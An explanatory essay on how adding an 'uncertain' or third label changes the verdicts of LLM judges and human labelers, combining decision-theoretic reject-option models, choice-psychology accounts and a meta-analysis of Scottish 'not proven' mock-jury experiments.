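# How an "Uncertain" Option Changes the Judgments of AI Graders and Human Labelers

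## Forced choices and third options in grading

Grading an AI system's output means giving it a label or a score. Companies grade a chatbot's answers to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, to stop harmful text before it reaches a user, and to collect examples for training. Human labelers, whom companies pay or recruit to judge outputs, long did most of this work. AI graders, also called LLM (large language model) judges, now do much of it. They are language models that receive an output together with instructions for judging it. Companies use them because there is too much output for people to review. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's software alone drafts the notes of more than a million medical visits a week. Clinicians cannot review text at that pace.

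Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

An AI grader reads each item together with a context and produces an evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The context usually contains a rubric, which gives the written criteria and the labels the grader may use. Adding a label therefore changes the grader's input on every item, and may shift its answers even on items that never receive the new label.

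A reward model is a related tool that scores new outputs without consulting a rubric. Developers train it on earlier judgments, then use its scores to train another model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models. One of them gives each response a single number, and the researchers counted the higher-scoring response as its choice. A single number can't represent "uncertain", so whoever trains such a model must first decide what to do with the uncertain labels.

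A forced choice is a question that the grader must answer with one of two definite labels, such as pass or fail. A third option is any other label, such as "uncertain", "can't tell" or "tie". The adverse label is the one that triggers a consequence, such as fail, unsafe or, in a courtroom, guilty. In experiments, mock jurors tend to convict less often when they can also return the Scottish verdict "not proven" than when they must choose between guilty and not guilty. Does an "uncertain" option likewise make AI graders and human labelers give the adverse label less often, and if so, are the adverse labels it removes the mistaken ones?

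### One note under two label sets

Abou Mrad and colleagues use the running example of an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical visits. The clinician tells a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the scribe's note omits this. Suppose a grader has the note and a transcript of the visit, and the rubric's only criterion is that the note must preserve every emergency instruction. If the transcript is complete, the item is easy to grade. The instruction is in the transcript but not in the note, so the note fails, whatever other labels the rubric permits.

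Now suppose the recording stopped two minutes before the end of the visit, before the clinician gave the instruction. Under pass/fail, the grader has to guess. It may answer "pass", because it found no instruction that the note omits, or "fail", because clinicians usually give such a warning to a patient with chest pain. Either guess looks the same in the records as an answer based on a full transcript. Under pass/fail/uncertain, the grader can answer "uncertain", and someone can then look for the missing two minutes.

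But a grader that has the full transcript can also choose the third label, and may do so even when the evidence supports a fail. The label alone doesn't show whether the evidence was insufficient or the grader avoided giving a fail.

### What depends on the adverse label

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish graders that only inform people, graders that select outputs (by blocking, ranking or routing them), and graders that train a model. A company using a grader only for information reports the share of fails as its failure rate. In a system that selects, a fail can block a note or send it to a clinician. In training, a fail lowers the reward, which moves the model away from whatever drew the fail. If a third option replaces deserved fails, the reported failure rate drops, more bad outputs can get through, and the training signal against them weakens.

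Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, put part of this in mathematical form. They mark an item as positive, say toxic, when the probability that a rater picks "toxic" reaches a cutoff τ; the creators of Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, set τ at 0.5. A content filter suppresses the marked items. The bias of the AI grader's estimate of how common toxicity is comes to

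B = (share of items marked from the AI grader's ratings) − (share marked from human ratings)

A negative B means that the AI grader understates toxicity relative to people.

The rate of adverse labels also changes easily with the prompt. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They also cite an evaluation of a pediatric advice system in which AI graders agreed with physicians on a safety scale with several levels, but passed 89–100% of the answers that the physicians had rated unsafe when the prompt asked for pass or fail. Neither result involves a third option, but both make it plausible that a label set could shift a grader's threshold, meaning how probable the adverse finding must seem before the grader gives the adverse label.

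Overall agreement with experts can hide such a shift when failures are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A grader that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95, the same number as a grader that catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones.

An uncertain label can be harmless or harmful depending on the counting rule, which turns such labels into a score or a decision. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent works through a simulated workday among colleagues, and an AI grader marks each of several checks as pass, fail or undecidable. In one task the agent is a television programming director and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has agreed in writing. On one of its three attempts, the study's best agent met 11 of the 12 checks but made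 the offer without approval, so it failed the whole day. If the grader had marked that check undecidable, the day would have had no score. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants on everyday tasks, instead counts a run with an ambiguous criterion and no failed ones as not passing.

"Fewer fails" is ambiguous because it can refer to the number of fails or to their share of the definite labels. Suppose a grader fails 40 of 100 outputs when it must choose pass or fail, and labels 20 of the 100 "uncertain" when that option is available. Coverage, the share of items with a definite label, is then 80%. If the uncertain labels all replaced fails, 20 fails remain, which is a quarter of the definite labels. If they all replaced passes, there are still 40 fails, but they now make up half of the definite labels.

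### What "uncertain" can mean

A single third option often has to serve for six different situations. The examples below are variations on the scribe's note.

| What the label records | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers are equal (a tie) | Two drafts of the note both contain the instruction and are equally complete | Nothing further; the tie is the finding |
| The evidence is missing | The recording stops before the visit ends | The rest of the recording |
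| The evidence conflicts | The transcript has "go to the emergency room"; the patient's handout has "call the office" | A decision about which source governs |
| The criterion does not apply | The clinician gave no emergency instruction | Nothing; the item leaves the count |
| The rubric allows more than one correct label | The note reads "return precautions discussed", and the rubric does not define "preserve" | A clearer rubric, or acceptance of both labels |
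| The grader lacks the competence to tell | The criterion concerns a drug dose, and the grader does not know the safe range | A better grader or a specialist |

Some designers use separate labels for several of these. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that fills in product catalogs. The system labels a value "unverified" if it lacks confirming evidence and "uncertain" if the evidence conflicts or is ambiguous. It publishes unverified values and sends uncertain ones to a person, so merging the two labels would mean either publishing disputed values or overloading the reviewers. The distinction between "unverified" and the failing label is less clear, because a value fails if the evidence contradicts it but also if the evidence does not support it.

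Fact-checking has similar categories. The grader's instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) define "insufficient" evidence as evidence that does not establish whether a claim is true or false. "Mixed" evidence both supports and refutes the claim, or would support it only if missing context were added.

*StructureClaw* (2026), a test of AI agents on structural engineering, separates criteria that do not apply from observations that the testers could not recover because a run or its record was incomplete. The guideline for human labelers in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also defines "not applicable" alongside "yes" and "no" for each thing they judge. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres and colleagues require the grader to give a reason for "undecidable", either insufficient evidence or a vague rubric, but they count a situation that never arose as insufficient evidence. They also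 tell the grader to decide whenever it can, even if the wording or the evidence is unclear.

The rubric itself can be at fault when its terms are ambiguous or vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call a term ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to bodies, feelings or reputations. A term is vague when its meaning is clear but its boundary is not, as with "tall". Defining a term resolves ambiguity but not vagueness. Gur-Arieh et al. argue that forcing a verdict on a borderline case leaves a value judgment to the model and presents the result as a plain application of the rule.

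Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choices with ratings in which raters may select every label they find reasonable, which gives a yes/no question three possible answers: yes, no, and both. Under a forced choice, a rater who finds both answers reasonable must pick one, and the record doesn't show that they also found the other reasonable. A "maybe" label restores this information if the instructions reserve it for items on which both answers are reasonable. A rater can be fully confident in such a "maybe" because it is a claim about the item and the rubric. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Developers who chose an AI grader by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could end up with one that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen using ratings that allowed several labels.

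*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), however, favors binary labels when the resulting action is also pass or fail, because they keep the decision boundary clear. Even then, it recommends having experts label new cases independently and using their disagreements to learn which cases should allow abstention.

Lack of competence is the hardest meaning for a label to capture. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes evidence missing from the supplied text from facts the grader does not know. In either case, a grader that cannot look anything up relies on its prior assumptions and may penalize a valid approach only because it is unfamiliar. Ignorance can therefore add adverse labels as well as remove them. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) also distinguishes a grader's ignorance of what experts would answer from disagreement among the experts themselves.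 More expert labels can reduce that ignorance but will not remove well-founded disagreement. A grader must also recognize its ignorance before it can report it. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that a grader cannot refer failures to clinicians if it does not recognize them.

### Labels, confidence scores and abstention rules

A grader can express doubt by choosing an "uncertain" label, or by choosing a definite label and reporting a confidence score with it. Separately, a designer can write an abstention rule that sets aside some verdicts after the grader has given them.

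The system that Li and colleagues studied has the last two but not the first. JEV, a commercial grader, returns a probability for every permitted label. The most probable label is the verdict, and its probability q is the confidence. A separate rule accepts the verdict if q reaches a fixed cutoff and otherwise sends the item to GPT-6, a stronger and more expensive model. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the rule sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain grader first searches the web and judges again, and the item goes to a person only if the grader is still uncertain.

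Abstention rules do not change the grader's prompt. They can withhold a fail, but they cannot change how readily the grader fails an item, which is the kind of effect a third verdict seems to have on jurors. Evidence that an abstention rule works therefore does not show how an "uncertain" label would affect the grader.

Real systems combine these devices, which can make their records misleading. In the fact-checking system of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the grader itself may answer "not enough information". A program also substitutes that label when, for example, the grader answers "refuted" but cites no passage that it rated as refuting the claim with confidence of at least 0.6. A count of "not enough information" labels therefore includes both the grader's answers and the program's substitutions. The grader in *Asking Back* (2026), a study of watermarks against the copying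 of AI models, may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" and reports a confidence that the researchers record but do not use. It is also instructed to answer "no" when uncertain, which leaves few cases where "abstain" would apply.

Confidence scores can also be unreliable. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty* tested a leading model on judging dice whose true bias the researchers knew. The model's stated confidence, taken at face value, did not predict its error.

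The label "not attempted", common in tests of factual question-answering, describes the answer. It is not an abstention by the grader, which may be entirely sure that the label applies. The label comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. An AI grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. As *Cortex* (2026) words it, "not attempted" applies when the answer "says it does not know", refuses, or is too vague to make a factual claim.

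In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that the grader labeled inconsistently. They had it grade each answer ten times, at a setting that makes its output more varied, and read the answers on which the ten grades differed most. One such answer, to a question about how many years a television character had worked in his department, said that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there a very long time. Even with three labels, the grader faces a forced choice between marking this as a wrong answer and marking it as no answer.

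### Prompt formats in common use

For single items, the simplest prompt asks a yes/no question, such as whether an article supports a sentence. The best-known version with a third option comes from Chen and Mueller's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023). They asked a model whether its own earlier answer was correct and let it reply correct, incorrect or "I am not sure". They scored these replies 1, 0 and 0.5 and averaged them over several rounds. CVS Health's *Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)* documents the same scheme as the default template of the software package UQLM, which also uses it to grade other models' answers. Because the template scores each uncertain reply as 0.5, ten uncertain replies get the same average as five correct and five incorrect ones. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a framework for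 grading by rubric, instead provides a "cannot assess" setting with a choice of strategies for handling it.

Prompts that compare two answers vary more. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) prints two of them. In one, the grader must choose the better output and can answer only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". The other has five verdicts, ranging from one output being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with "Tie, relatively the same" in the middle, and the grader may not say that both or neither are good. Chiang and colleagues (2024) use a similar five-step scale in *Chatbot Arena*. In the standard three-option prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), the grader answers A, B, or C for a tie. With the prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N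 Decisions Fail* (2026), the grader chooses A, B or a tie and also gives a confidence score from 1 to 5.

Four-option prompts split the tie. Gu and colleagues describe the added labels as a "both good tie" and a "both bad tie". Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, has buttons for A, B, tie and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the last of these as a vote that a person casts when

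max(q_a, q_b) < r

Here q_a and q_b are the qualities the voter perceives in the two answers, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. A tie depends only on the difference between q_a and q_b, so two equally poor answers can be a tie and "both bad" at the same time.

Voting data support this distinction. Chen and colleagues tracked about 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes, and its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. The share of ties did not change, while the share of votes naming a winner fell correspondingly. "Both are bad" is the closest equivalent to an adverse label in a comparison, and a three-option prompt that offers only "tie" besides the two winners cannot record it.

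## What a third option should do to verdicts in theory

Suppose a grader judges every item as well as the evidence allows and chooses labels only to limit the harm from its mistakes. Once it can answer "uncertain", it should give fewer adverse labels if a person can review the uncertain items with little enough effort. If the system instead treats those items exactly like passes, the grader has no reason to give fewer adverse labels, and any drop must come from its psychology.

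### The cost of each label

The standard model comes from research on pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a system that may "reject" an item, meaning decline to classify it. In the version given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek's *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system finds the definite label with the lowest expected loss, and rejects the item if that loss is greater than the loss from rejecting.

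Let p be the probability that an item deserves the adverse label, given everything the grader has seen. A wrong adverse label costs a, a wrong clearance costs b, and "uncertain" costs u whatever the truth is, for example because a clinician must spend ten minutes on the item. Correct labels cost nothing. The expected costs are then

adverse label: (1 − p)a

clearance: pb

"uncertain": u

Under forced choice the grader compares only the costs of the two definite labels. The adverse label is cheaper when (1 − p)a < pb, which rearranges to

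p > a/(a + b)

With the third option, the adverse label must also cost less than u. That requires (1 − p)a < u, or

p > 1 − u/a

Clearance likewise requires pb < u, or

p < u/b

Between these two thresholds "uncertain" is the cheapest answer. There is a gap between them only if u/b is smaller than 1 − u/a, which means

u < ab/(a + b)

The right-hand side is the highest expected cost of guessing, which occurs at the forced-choice threshold, where both definite labels have the same expected cost. If "uncertain" costs more than that, a careful grader never uses it. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) derives this limit, and *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the thresholds in a more general form in which correct labels may also have costs.

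When both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1, the thresholds are symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a rejection penalty of 0.2, so the system gives the positive label above 0.8, gives the negative label below 0.2, and rejects items in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to the positive label, so a grader that estimates probabilities badly can still follow the rule if it can tell which side of each threshold an item is on.

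Whenever the third option is worth using, it raises the probability of guilt required for the adverse label and lowers the maximum probability at which a case can be cleared. Under this model, each definite label should therefore become rarer or stay as common as it was.

### A worked example

Suppose the penalty is 4 for a wrong adverse label, 1 for a wrong clearance and 0.5 for "uncertain". The third option is useful here because its penalty is below the limit ab/(a + b), which is 0.8. Under forced choice, the adverse label requires p above 0.8. With the third option, the adverse label requires p above 0.875, clearance requires p below 0.5, and "uncertain" is the best answer between those values. For 1,000 items with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the results are as follows:

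| | Forced choice | With "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse labels | 200 | 125 |
| Mistaken adverse labels | 20 | about 8 |
| Clearances | 800 | 500 |
| Mistaken clearances | 320 | 125 |
| Uncertain | none | 375 |
| Total expected cost | 400 | about 344 |

The third option removes 75 adverse labels. Each had a probability between 0.8 and 0.875 of being correct, so about 63 were right and 12 were wrong. Removing them lowers the error rate among adverse labels from 10% to about 6%, but the grader loses roughly five correct findings for each mistake it avoids. This trade is worthwhile only because someone will look at the uncertain items.

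About 258 of the 375 uncertain items should get the adverse label, including 195 that the grader would have cleared under forced choice. If reviewers label all 375 correctly, the system produces about 383 adverse findings, nearly twice as many as before. A third option can therefore make the whole system stricter even when it makes the grader more lenient.

The adverse share of the items with a definite label stays at 20% (125 of 625). If probabilities are evenly spread, this holds for any useful value of u, because the range of p that leads to an adverse label has width u/a, the range that leads to clearance has width u/b, and the ratio of these widths does not depend on u. Real items rarely have evenly spread probabilities, so in practice the share can rise or fall.

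Small changes in u can greatly change the number of uncertain items. Raising u from 0.5 to 0.72 cuts that number from 375 to 100, and at 0.8 none are left. Pietraszek noticed the same sensitivity in simulations and suggested that designers who cannot estimate u should limit abstentions instead. If c items arrive each hour and reviewers can handle m of them, the grader may abstain on at most a fraction m/c. Franc and colleagues proved that limiting abstentions, limiting the loss from errors among accepted items, and penalizing abstention all lead to the same kind of rule. A team that can review only 100 of the 1,000 items should therefore act as if u were 0.72. The grader would then give 180 adverse labels and 720 clearances.

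A single probability does not show the reason for the doubt. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish rejecting an item because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel, meaning unlike what the system has learned. A p of 0.5 may reflect conflicting evidence or no evidence, and the cost model treats both alike. A designer can use the model to decide how often to use a third option, but not how many kinds of "uncertain" to offer.

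### When "uncertain" has the same consequence as clearance

Many third labels don't trigger a review. The Scottish verdict "not proven" acquits the defendant, just as "not guilty" does. A content filter that blocks only outputs labeled "fail" also lets through the ones labeled "uncertain".

In such a system, "uncertain" is wrong whenever clearance would be wrong and carries the same penalty, so its expected penalty is pb. The adverse label is still the better choice only when its expected penalty is below pb, so its threshold stays at a/(a + b), and the example still has 200 adverse labels. The other 800 items can be split between "clear" and "uncertain" in any proportion without changing the total penalty. Pietraszek's model covers this case because it lets the penalty for abstaining depend on the true label. If abstaining on an item that deserves the adverse label carries at least as large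 a penalty as clearing it, the two-label rule is already the best one.

When "uncertain" counts as a failure, as it does in ShellBench when a run has an ambiguous criterion, adding the option should not change the number of passes. Graders can replace any number of "fail" verdicts with "uncertain" without changing the outcome, so a drop in reported fails would reflect only the new label.

Judges may not see the costs as the designer does. Jurors might believe that "not proven" damages the accused's reputation. They would then consider it a smaller mistake than "not guilty" when the accused is guilty, and a small injustice when the accused is innocent. Suppose they set these costs at 0.8 and 0.1, and keep the cost of a wrongful conviction at 4 and of a wrong "not guilty" at 1. The threshold for conviction rises from 0.80 to about 0.83, and convictions in the example fall from 200 to 170. The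 fall comes entirely from the jurors' beliefs about a label that has no separate legal effect. Hu shows that different sets of costs can lead to the same decisions once abstention is possible, so we can't infer such beliefs from verdicts alone.

### Psychological accounts of a drop

Proportional absorption is the simplest account of how a new option affects the old ones. In the choice rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, every option has a weight w, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight:

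P(adverse) = w_adverse / (w_adverse + w_clear + w_uncertain)

Under Luce's rule, a new label enlarges the denominator for both definite labels, so the ratio between them does not change. If "uncertain" takes 375 of the 1,000 items, 200 adverse labels and 800 clearances fall to 125 and 500. The cost-minimizing grader produces the same totals, although judges who follow Luce's rule need not weigh costs. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to check which items became uncertain. The cost-minimizing grader uses "uncertain" only when p is between 0.5 and 0.875. Under Luce's rule, if the weight of "uncertain" does not depend on the evidence, some easy items will also get that label.

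Luce's rule is one version of a broader assumption that Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, call context-independence. Under this assumption, a diner who prefers chicken to pasta should not switch to pasta after learning that the restaurant also serves fish. They allow an exception when the added option carries information. If the restaurant also serves veal parmesan, it may specialize in Italian food, which is a good reason to try the pasta. An "uncertain" label can also carry information, because it suggests that the designer expects some items to be undecidable.

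People often violate context-independence even when the added option gives them no new information. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) lists three effects central to this research: similarity, compromise and attraction. In a similarity effect, the new option mainly takes choices from the option it resembles. "Not proven" resembles "not guilty" because both acquit, so on this account it would replace "not guilty" verdicts and leave most convictions unchanged.

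The compromise effect makes an option more popular when it lies between two others. Simonson, in *Choice Based on Reasons*, explained it by proposing that people who are unsure of their preferences choose whatever they can best justify. Chris Guthrie's *Panacea or Pandora's Box?* recounts an experiment in which half the participants preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When Simonson and Tversky added an expensive model, 57% chose the mid-priced camera, or about 72% of those who chose either of the original two. "Uncertain" lies between pass and fail, so it should attract judges who want to avoid both extremes. They should then choose both pass and fail less often, though the account does not predict which will lose more.

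A middle option need not favor leniency either. In *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, Kaplan and Simon report an experiment by Vidmar in which 54% of simulated jurors acquitted when the only guilty verdict was first-degree murder, compared with 8% when they could consider manslaughter and second-degree murder. Those middle verdicts counted as convictions. Adding "severe fail" to a pass/fail rubric could similarly make an ordinary "fail" the comfortable middle choice.

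In the attraction effect, or decoy effect, adding an option that is similar to an existing one but clearly worse makes people more likely to choose the existing one. Kelman and colleagues asked students to advise a professor who believed that her university had denied her tenure because of her gender. The university offered either $45,000 and an admission of liability, or an affirmative action plan without money or an admission. The students split evenly between the two. Another group also saw a third offer, $35,000 to the professor's favorite charity with an admission of liability, and 74% of them chose the $45,000.

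If judges see "uncertain" as an inferior kind of pass, the decoy effect should increase passes and reduce fails. If they see it as an inferior kind of fail, it should do the opposite. Either way, judges would give one of the definite labels more often than they would without the third option, which neither the cost model nor Luce's rule allows. But the effect may not occur outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction*, knew of only five studies that had found it with choices that were not highly stylized. Shoppers comparing televisions look at the pictures on the screens, whereas participants in a typical experiment see only a quality score and a price. A grader reading a full medical note is more like the shopper, so the decoy effect is a weak candidate for explaining its verdicts.

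Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer that saves effort instead of working out the best one. "Uncertain" is such an answer if the rubric doesn't require judges to explain it. It will replace fails if judges must cite the faulty passage to give a fail and need no justification to give a pass. But judges who wanted to save effort could already pass everything they had not read. For them, "uncertain" replaces careless passes, and the number of fails does not change.

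If labelers choose "uncertain" to save effort (satisficing), they should choose it more often on long items and late in a session, even where the evidence is clear. If they choose it because the judgment is difficult, they should choose it where the evidence is balanced. Dhar (1997) found that consumers put off a choice more often when the options were close in attractiveness, which fits difficulty better than satisficing.

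A new label can reduce adverse labels even if nobody chooses it, because it can raise the threshold for an adverse judgment. The words "not proven" may remind jurors that they must decide whether the prosecution has proved its case, which is a stricter test than whether the accused probably did it. Some would then acquit where they would otherwise have convicted, and "not guilty" verdicts could rise along with "not proven" ones. Parker and Schrift, in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, similarly argue that the option to choose nothing may change what consumers choose even when they don't select it. An easy test of this account is to explain the standard of proof equally well to jurors with and without the "not proven" option. If the label works only as a reminder, the difference between the two groups should disappear.

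Whether such a shift helps depends on where the threshold started. Suppose that, with the same 1,000 items and costs, jurors convict whenever p exceeds 0.7, which is too low. A reminder that moves them to 0.8 turns 100 convictions into acquittals and lowers the expected cost by 25. If they had moved from 0.8 to 0.9 instead, there would also have been 100 fewer convictions, but the expected cost would have risen by 25. An experiment that only counts verdicts cannot distinguish these cases. It needs items for which the experimenter knows the right answer or the strength of the evidence.

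### Measuring the change

The adverse share of all items is the number of adverse labels divided by the number of items judged. The adverse share of decided items leaves the uncertain ones out of the denominator. The two shares are equal under forced choice. The table gives both for several hypothetical outcomes on the same 1,000 items.

| Outcome | Adverse | Clear | Uncertain | Adverse share of all items | Adverse share of decided items |
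|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| "Uncertain" absorbs both labels in proportion | 140 | 560 | 300 | 14% | 20% |
| "Uncertain" replaces only clearances | 200 | 500 | 300 | 20% | 28.6% |
| "Uncertain" replaces only adverse labels | 100 | 800 | 100 | 10% | 11.1% |
| The threshold moves and few judges use "uncertain" | 100 | 880 | 20 | 10% | 10.2% |

Adverse labels make up a smaller share of all items whenever there are fewer of them. They make up a larger share of decided items whenever clearances fall by a larger proportion than adverse labels do. The two measures therefore move in opposite directions when both kinds of label become rarer but clearances fall by the larger proportion.

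This can happen without any psychological effect. Suppose the costs are the same as in the worked example, but 300 of the 1,000 items are spread evenly below p = 0.5 and the other 700 evenly above it. Under forced choice, the cost-minimizing grader gives 280 adverse labels and 720 clearances. With the third option, it gives 175 adverse labels and 300 clearances, and marks the other 525 items uncertain. The adverse share of all items falls from 28% to 17.5%, while the adverse share of decided items rises from 28% to 36.8%. Depending on which share is reported, the grader could truthfully be described as more lenient or as having a higher failure rate.

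To test whether judges give the adverse label less often, it is safer to measure that label's share of all items than its share of decided items. A split-ballot experiment assigns judges to the two label sets at random, so both groups judge comparable items. Once the analyst drops the uncertain items, the remaining items are no longer comparable, because the judges in one group chose which ones to remove. The share of decided items still matters in practice because it is the failure rate a company will see if it ignores uncertain labels.

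Studies express the difference between two groups in two common ways. The risk difference subtracts one share from the other. In the last example it is −10.5 percentage points for all items and +8.8 points for decided items. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of adverse labels divided by the number of other labels in the same count:

odds ratio = (odds with the third option) / (odds under forced choice)

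The odds ratio is (175/825) / (280/720), or about 0.55, for all items and (175/300) / (280/720), or 1.5, for decided items. A ratio below 1 means the adverse label has become less common, and a ratio above 1 means it has become more common.

An odds ratio alone does not show how many verdicts changed, because that also depends on the starting rate. With an odds ratio of 0.5, the share of adverse labels could fall from 90% to about 82%, or from 2% to about 1%. On 1,000 items, the first change removes about 82 adverse labels and the second about 10.

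## Mock juries with and without a "not proven" verdict

For almost three centuries, Scottish juries could acquit with a verdict of either "not guilty" or "not proven". In experiments, some mock jurors can choose guilty, not guilty or not proven, while others given the same evidence can choose only guilty or not guilty. Individual jurors with three verdicts convict about ten percentage points less often on average, but experiments have not yet found this difference in the verdicts of whole juries.

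### A second way to acquit

Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Beyond Doubt*, trace the "not proven" verdict to the 17th century, when Scottish juries began to decide only whether particular facts were "proven" or "not proven" and left the question of guilt to the judge. A trial in 1728 restored the jury's right to find someone not guilty, but juries kept "not proven" as a second form of acquittal. It was never legally defined. Judges told jurors that both acquittals had the same effect, and the appeal court discouraged any further explanation. From 2015 to 2020, "not proven" made up 30.5% of acquittals by juries and 14.7% of acquittals in the less serious cases that judges and lay justices decide without a jury.

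Supporters said the verdict protected against wrongful conviction, because a juror who suspected the accused but found the proof too weak could acquit without saying "not guilty". Critics objected that it stigmatized people the law presumed innocent, and that jurors could use it to avoid settling their disagreements.

The Scottish Parliament voted in September 2025 to abolish the "not proven" verdict. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the change applies to all new criminal trials from 1 January 2026. On the same date, the majority needed for a conviction rose from a simple majority of the 15 jurors (eight votes) to two thirds (ten votes).

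### Ten mock trials

A second acquittal verdict should not affect convictions if jurors choose verdicts only to avoid mistakes, and the early experiments seemed to support this. Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007), in *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*, gave 104 people in Australia written accounts of a murder trial and of a civil case against a city council over a death. They later tested a murder case with an audio recording, and concluded that "not proven" mainly replaced "not guilty". Hope, Greene and colleagues (2008), in *A third verdict option*, found that convictions fell significantly in only one version of an assault case. Curley, MacLean and colleagues, in *The Bastard verdict* (2019), played two six-minute recordings about homicide trials to 128 people, most of them students. The listeners' first verdicts were guilty in 25 of 64 cases with two options and 18 of 64 with three, a difference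 that chance could easily explain.

Two later teams used films shot in real courtrooms. For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019), Rachel Ormston and colleagues showed 863 mock jurors an hour-long rape or assault trial, with actors as witnesses and a senior judge giving the usual directions. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2022), in *Proven and not proven*, showed a 53-minute murder trial online to 227 people. Of these, 157 chose from either the two ordinary verdicts, guilty and not guilty, or the three Scottish ones, which add not proven.

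*The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) combined the ten mock trials from these five projects. The table shows how many jurors convicted. The figures for the two Scottish Government films count jurors' verdicts before deliberation, and those for the two homicide recordings include both verdicts from each listener.

| Mock trial | Form | Convicted, two verdicts | Convicted, three verdicts |
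|---|---|---|---|
| Smithson and colleagues, murder | Text | 9 of 52 (17%) | 5 of 52 (10%) |
| Smithson and colleagues, civil case | Text | 26 of 52 (50%) | 33 of 52 (63%) |
| Smithson and colleagues, murder | Audio | 6 of 24 (25%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Hope and colleagues, sexual assault | Text | 27 of 44 (61%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Hope and colleagues, physical assault | Text | 24 of 69 (35%) | 16 of 73 (22%) |
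| Scottish Government, rape | Film | 95 of 214 (44%) | 75 of 215 (35%) |
| Scottish Government, physical assault | Film | 69 of 216 (32%) | 43 of 218 (20%) |
| Curley and colleagues (2019), first homicide | Audio | 27 of 64 (42%) | 14 of 64 (22%) |
| Curley and colleagues (2019), second homicide | Audio | 15 of 64 (23%) | 12 of 64 (19%) |
| Curley and colleagues (2022), murder | Film | 46 of 78 (59%) | 28 of 79 (35%) |

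In nine of the ten trials, a smaller share of jurors convicted when they had three verdicts. The exception was the civil case, where the defendant was a council and nobody's liberty was at stake. Across all the trials, the conviction rate was 39.2% with two verdicts and 28.7% with three. Jackson and colleagues also compared the two groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons, so that a trial with unusually strong evidence or unequal groups could not distort the result. The odds ratio for conviction with three verdicts rather than two was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.76), or 0.55 without the civil case.

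Only three of the ten trials showed a significant fall in convictions on their own, which helps to explain the early conclusions. In the first murder case, convictions fell by almost half, but the difference was only four people. The amount of data also mattered in the 2019 homicide study. When its researchers later counted both verdicts from each listener, convictions fell from 42 of 128 to 26 of 128, and they reported that "not proven" did reduce convictions.

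The total of 1,778 is a count of verdicts, though it is usually described as a count of jurors. Only 1,546 people took part, and 232 of them judged two cases each, so some of the verdicts are not independent of each other. Jackson and colleagues found no sign that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished, but a check based on ten trials would detect only a very large imbalance.

### How the result depends on the case

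Nobody has shown that the odds ratio of 0.59 holds however strong or weak the evidence is. Almost half of the verdicts come from the two Scottish Government films, in which the researchers balanced the evidence so that jurors would discuss "not proven". If the ratio did hold for all cases, it would lower a conviction rate of 90% to about 84%, and a rate of 10% to about 6%.

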